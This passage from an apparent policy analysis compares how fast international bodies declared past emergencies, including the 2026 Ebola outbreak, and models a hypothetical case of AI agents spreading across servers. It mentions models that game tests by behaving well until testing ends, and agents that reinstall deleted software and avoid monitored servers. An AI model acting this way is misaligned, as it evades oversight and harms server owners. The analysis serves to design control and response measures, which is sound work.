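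In January 2020 the evidence itself was in dispute. WHO had learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on December 31, 2019. Its emergency committee met on January 22 and 23 and was divided, with several members saying it was too early to declare an emergency and objecting to having to choose between yes and no. The committee met again on January 30, after the virus had spread between people in several countries outside China, and the director-general declared an emergency that day.

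Between the two meetings, confirmed cases in China rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700, doubling roughly every two days, though part of the increase came from wider testing. A declaration a week earlier still might not have changed much, since many governments did little in the month after the actual declaration.

### The amended health rules

Slow action on COVID-19 led governments to amend the International Health Regulations (Think Global Health). The new text took effect on September 19, 2025, and applies to 182 of the 196 participating states (WHO, *International Health Regulations*). The United States and a few other countries formally rejected the amendments, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty (South Centre, 2025).

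The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. After the 2014 epidemic, the Ebola panel had suggested an intermediate level for raising the alarm before a full emergency. WHO (2015) agreed to let governments discuss it, but the amendments did not create one. An intermediate level might have suited the divided committee of 2020 better than a second, more demanding category.

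WHO used the amended rules for Ebola in May 2026. On May 5 it received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. A local laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola, and all were negative. The national laboratory then found Bundibugyo virus, a different Ebola species, and confirmed it on May 15 (WHO, 2026). Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

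The director-general declared an emergency on May 17. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the disease and how far it had spread. But eight of the first 13 samples at the national laboratory had been positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. WHO later corrected its statement because a second test on a reported patient in Kinshasa was negative, but the justification for the declaration had not depended on that patient.

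This was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on May 19 and agreed with the decision. The earlier rules also let a director-general declare an emergency once the affected governments agreed, so the faster procedure did not come from the amendments.

The 20 negative samples show how sequential testing can mislead. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) notes that GeneXpert, a widely used testing machine, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. Investigators who counted every negative as evidence of safety would have stopped testing with the wrong answer. A test that cannot detect a danger has a likelihood ratio of 1, so repeating it adds no evidence. The same applies to clean results from an AI model that recognizes every test and behaves well until the test ends.

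### Delays in past cases

The table below compares these outbreaks with the other cases in earlier sections. "Independent confirmation" means a check by someone other than the accuser or the body that acted.

| Case | First signal | Action | Days | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | March 23, 2014, WHO reports the outbreak | WHO emergency, August 8 | 138 | Before |
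| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019, cluster in Wuhan | WHO emergency, January 30, 2020 | 30 | Before |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 5, 2026, alert to WHO | WHO emergency, May 17 | 12 | Before, by two national laboratories |
| Boeing 737 MAX | March 10, 2019, second crash | US grounding, March 13, after many separate national ones | 3 | After, apart from satellite data |
| Salisbury poisoning | March 4, 2018, attack | Main wave of expulsions, March 26 | 22 | After, and only of the chemical |
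| Warnings about Ukraine | November 2021, briefing to NATO | First EU sanctions, February 23, 2022 | About 100 | Before, through Russia's own actions |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017, attack | Joint accusation, February 15, 2018 | 233 | None by an international body |
| Microsoft Exchange | March 2, 2021, disclosure | Joint accusation, July 19 | 139 | None by an international body |
| Viasat | February 24, 2022, attack | Joint accusation, May 10 | 75 | None by an international body |
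| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | June 11, 2026, Amazon's warning | US order, June 12 (one government) | 1 | None published |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July 25, 2026, first known activity | Institute ends the tests, July 28 (one government) | 3 | After |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 9, 2026, first known activity | OpenAI identifies its models, July 20 (no government order) | 11 | At the same time, from Hugging Face's records |

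None of these cases involved a joint order to stop an AI system, so they can only suggest how long one might take. The starting dates are also debatable. The 737 MAX delay was 135 days instead of 3 if counted from the first crash in October 2018, and the first known Ebola patient of 2026 fell ill eleven days before the alert.

The authorities that acted fastest, such as the British institute and the aviation regulators, did not have to persuade a foreign government first. The joint cyber accusations took months even though they didn't stop anything, so even a modest action can be slow when the suspect is hostile and nobody has set a deadline.

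The 2026 Ebola declaration is the only international decision in the table that took less than two weeks and followed independent confirmation. The affected governments cooperated, two laboratories could identify the virus, and WHO already had a procedure. An AI emergency might have none of these advantages.

### An AI emergency under three standards

In an invented emergency, a developer in the country of Corrin serves a model from data centers there and in two other countries, Arden and Belmar. On day 0, a company in Belmar finds that automated agents have installed unexplained software on 50 rented servers. The number of affected servers then doubles every two days. The developer blames a customer's faulty automation, but the agents might be building a network for an attack. The agents still need the developer's service to run, so the three countries could stop them by suspending it together.

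The governments first work through each stage in order:

| Day | What happens | Probability of danger | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **Signal.** The company reports the software | – | 50 |
| 1 | **Verification.** Belmar's institute confirms that nobody authorized it | – | 70 |
| 3 | **Attribution.** The developer's logs identify the model | – | 140 |
| 4 | **Sharing.** Corrin lets the other two countries see the logs | 1% | 200 |
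| 6 | **Joint assessment.** Agents do the same thing in a test network | 3% | 400 |
| 8 | The developer's repair fails | 8% | 800 |
| 10 | No customer's instructions explain the behavior | 21% | 1,600 |
| 12 | Deleted software reappears | 45% | 3,200 |
| 14 | Arden's separately built test gives the same result | 71% | 6,400 |
| 16 | The agents avoid servers with monitoring software | 88% | 12,800 |
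| 18 | Corrin's own institute confirms the danger | 96% | 25,600 |

Each finding from day 6 onward has a likelihood ratio of 3. The evidence meets a standard of 10 percent on day 10, 50 percent on day 14, and 95 percent on day 18. Ministers then need a day to decide, and the developer needs another to carry out the order, so the suspension begins on day 12, 16 or 20.

Much of this work could happen at the same time. Suppose the three institutes already have access to the leading models and begin testing the most likely ones on day 1, while the developer searches its logs and Corrin clears the logs for release. Each institute produces one independent finding every two days, so together they produce three in that time. Testing then takes two days under the low standard, four under the middle one, and six under the high one. Attribution and sharing still take three days.

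| Standard of proof | Stages in sequence | Stages in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stopped on day 12, 3,200 servers | Stopped on day 6, 400 servers |
| 50% | Stopped on day 16, 12,800 servers | Stopped on day 7, about 570 servers |
| 95% | Stopped on day 20, 51,200 servers | Stopped on day 9, about 1,100 servers |

Well-prepared governments that required a 95 percent standard of proof would act three days sooner than unprepared ones that accepted 10 percent. That saving depends on the institutes using separately built tests. Some findings also can't be made until others have been. For example, nobody can show that a repair has failed until the developer has tried one.

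### Delays that a lower standard does not remove

In the parallel version, dropping the standard from 10 percent to nothing would save no time, because testing to the 10 percent standard takes only two days and the governments must wait a third day for the logs anyway. They then need two days to meet and carry out the order. They could shorten this by drafting the order and testing hospitals' backup systems while the institutes work.

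The delay in this example starts when somebody notices the software, but harm may start much earlier. One of Anthropic's 2026 incidents went unnoticed for months. Reporting rules can add more delay. If harm doubles every two days, it grows by a factor of 1.4 within California's 24-hour deadline, the shortest that Zhang and colleagues compared. Under the House kill-switch bill's fifteen-day deadline, it could grow by a factor of about 180 before officials heard of it.

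Some incidents could move faster than any of these steps, and Gruetzemacher thinks certain losses of control may happen too fast for humans to decide on a response. For accidental ones, such as runaway competition between agents for computing power, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a falling stock market. For a system that deliberately resists control, it recommends escalation that people authorize and that continues until they have verified that the threat is gone. With circuit breakers, governments don't have to make a joint decision during the emergency, but they still have to agree beforehand on what will trigger the breakers.

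### What preparation saves and what it costs

Prior access saves time without lowering the standard of proof, so it does not make any one investigation more likely to cause a false alarm. It could still lead to more false alarms by making investigations easier to start. At the 50 percent standard in the Wald example, 100 investigations of safe models a year would cause about one false alarm every two and a half years, while 1,000 would cause about four a year. Each additional institute with access is also another place from which the model could be stolen.

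A pre-agreed trigger saves more time. If the three governments had agreed to suspend a model whenever its agents installed unauthorized software on 50 servers, Belmar's institute could verify the count on day 1 and the developer could suspend the model on day 2, with about 100 servers affected. This assumes that the developer can identify its own agents within a day. But the evidence behind the order would be weaker. If the trigger caught 90 percent of dangerous models but also 5 percent of safe ones, a model that met it would have only a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, so the governments would order more than five needless suspensions for every justified one.

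*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry to prepare such responses. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger it. A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps. Arden might discover, for instance, that it planned to rely on logs that Corrin did not plan to release. The paper cites the health regulations' deadlines as a useful model, but notes that AI incidents often lack the clear categories that exist for diseases and nuclear accidents. It also warns that false positives create pressure to relax standards.

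Governments can limit the harm of acting early by making suspensions expire. If, in the 10,000 investigations, they suspended a model for two weeks at the 10 percent standard and renewed the suspension only if the evidence passed 50 percent in that time, they would suspend 96 dangerous models and 354 safe ones. If one further finding arrived every two days, they would renew the suspension for 84 of the dangerous models and 34 of the safe ones. About 320 needless suspensions would end within two weeks.

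The other 12 dangerous models would return to service because the investigators ran out of time. If every suspension instead continued until the evidence reached one of the two limits, investigators would catch nearly all of them, but would take about 20 days on average to decide on each safe model. A single automatic two-week extension would reduce the number of dangerous models returned this way from 12 to about 2, without letting a temporary stop continue indefinitely.
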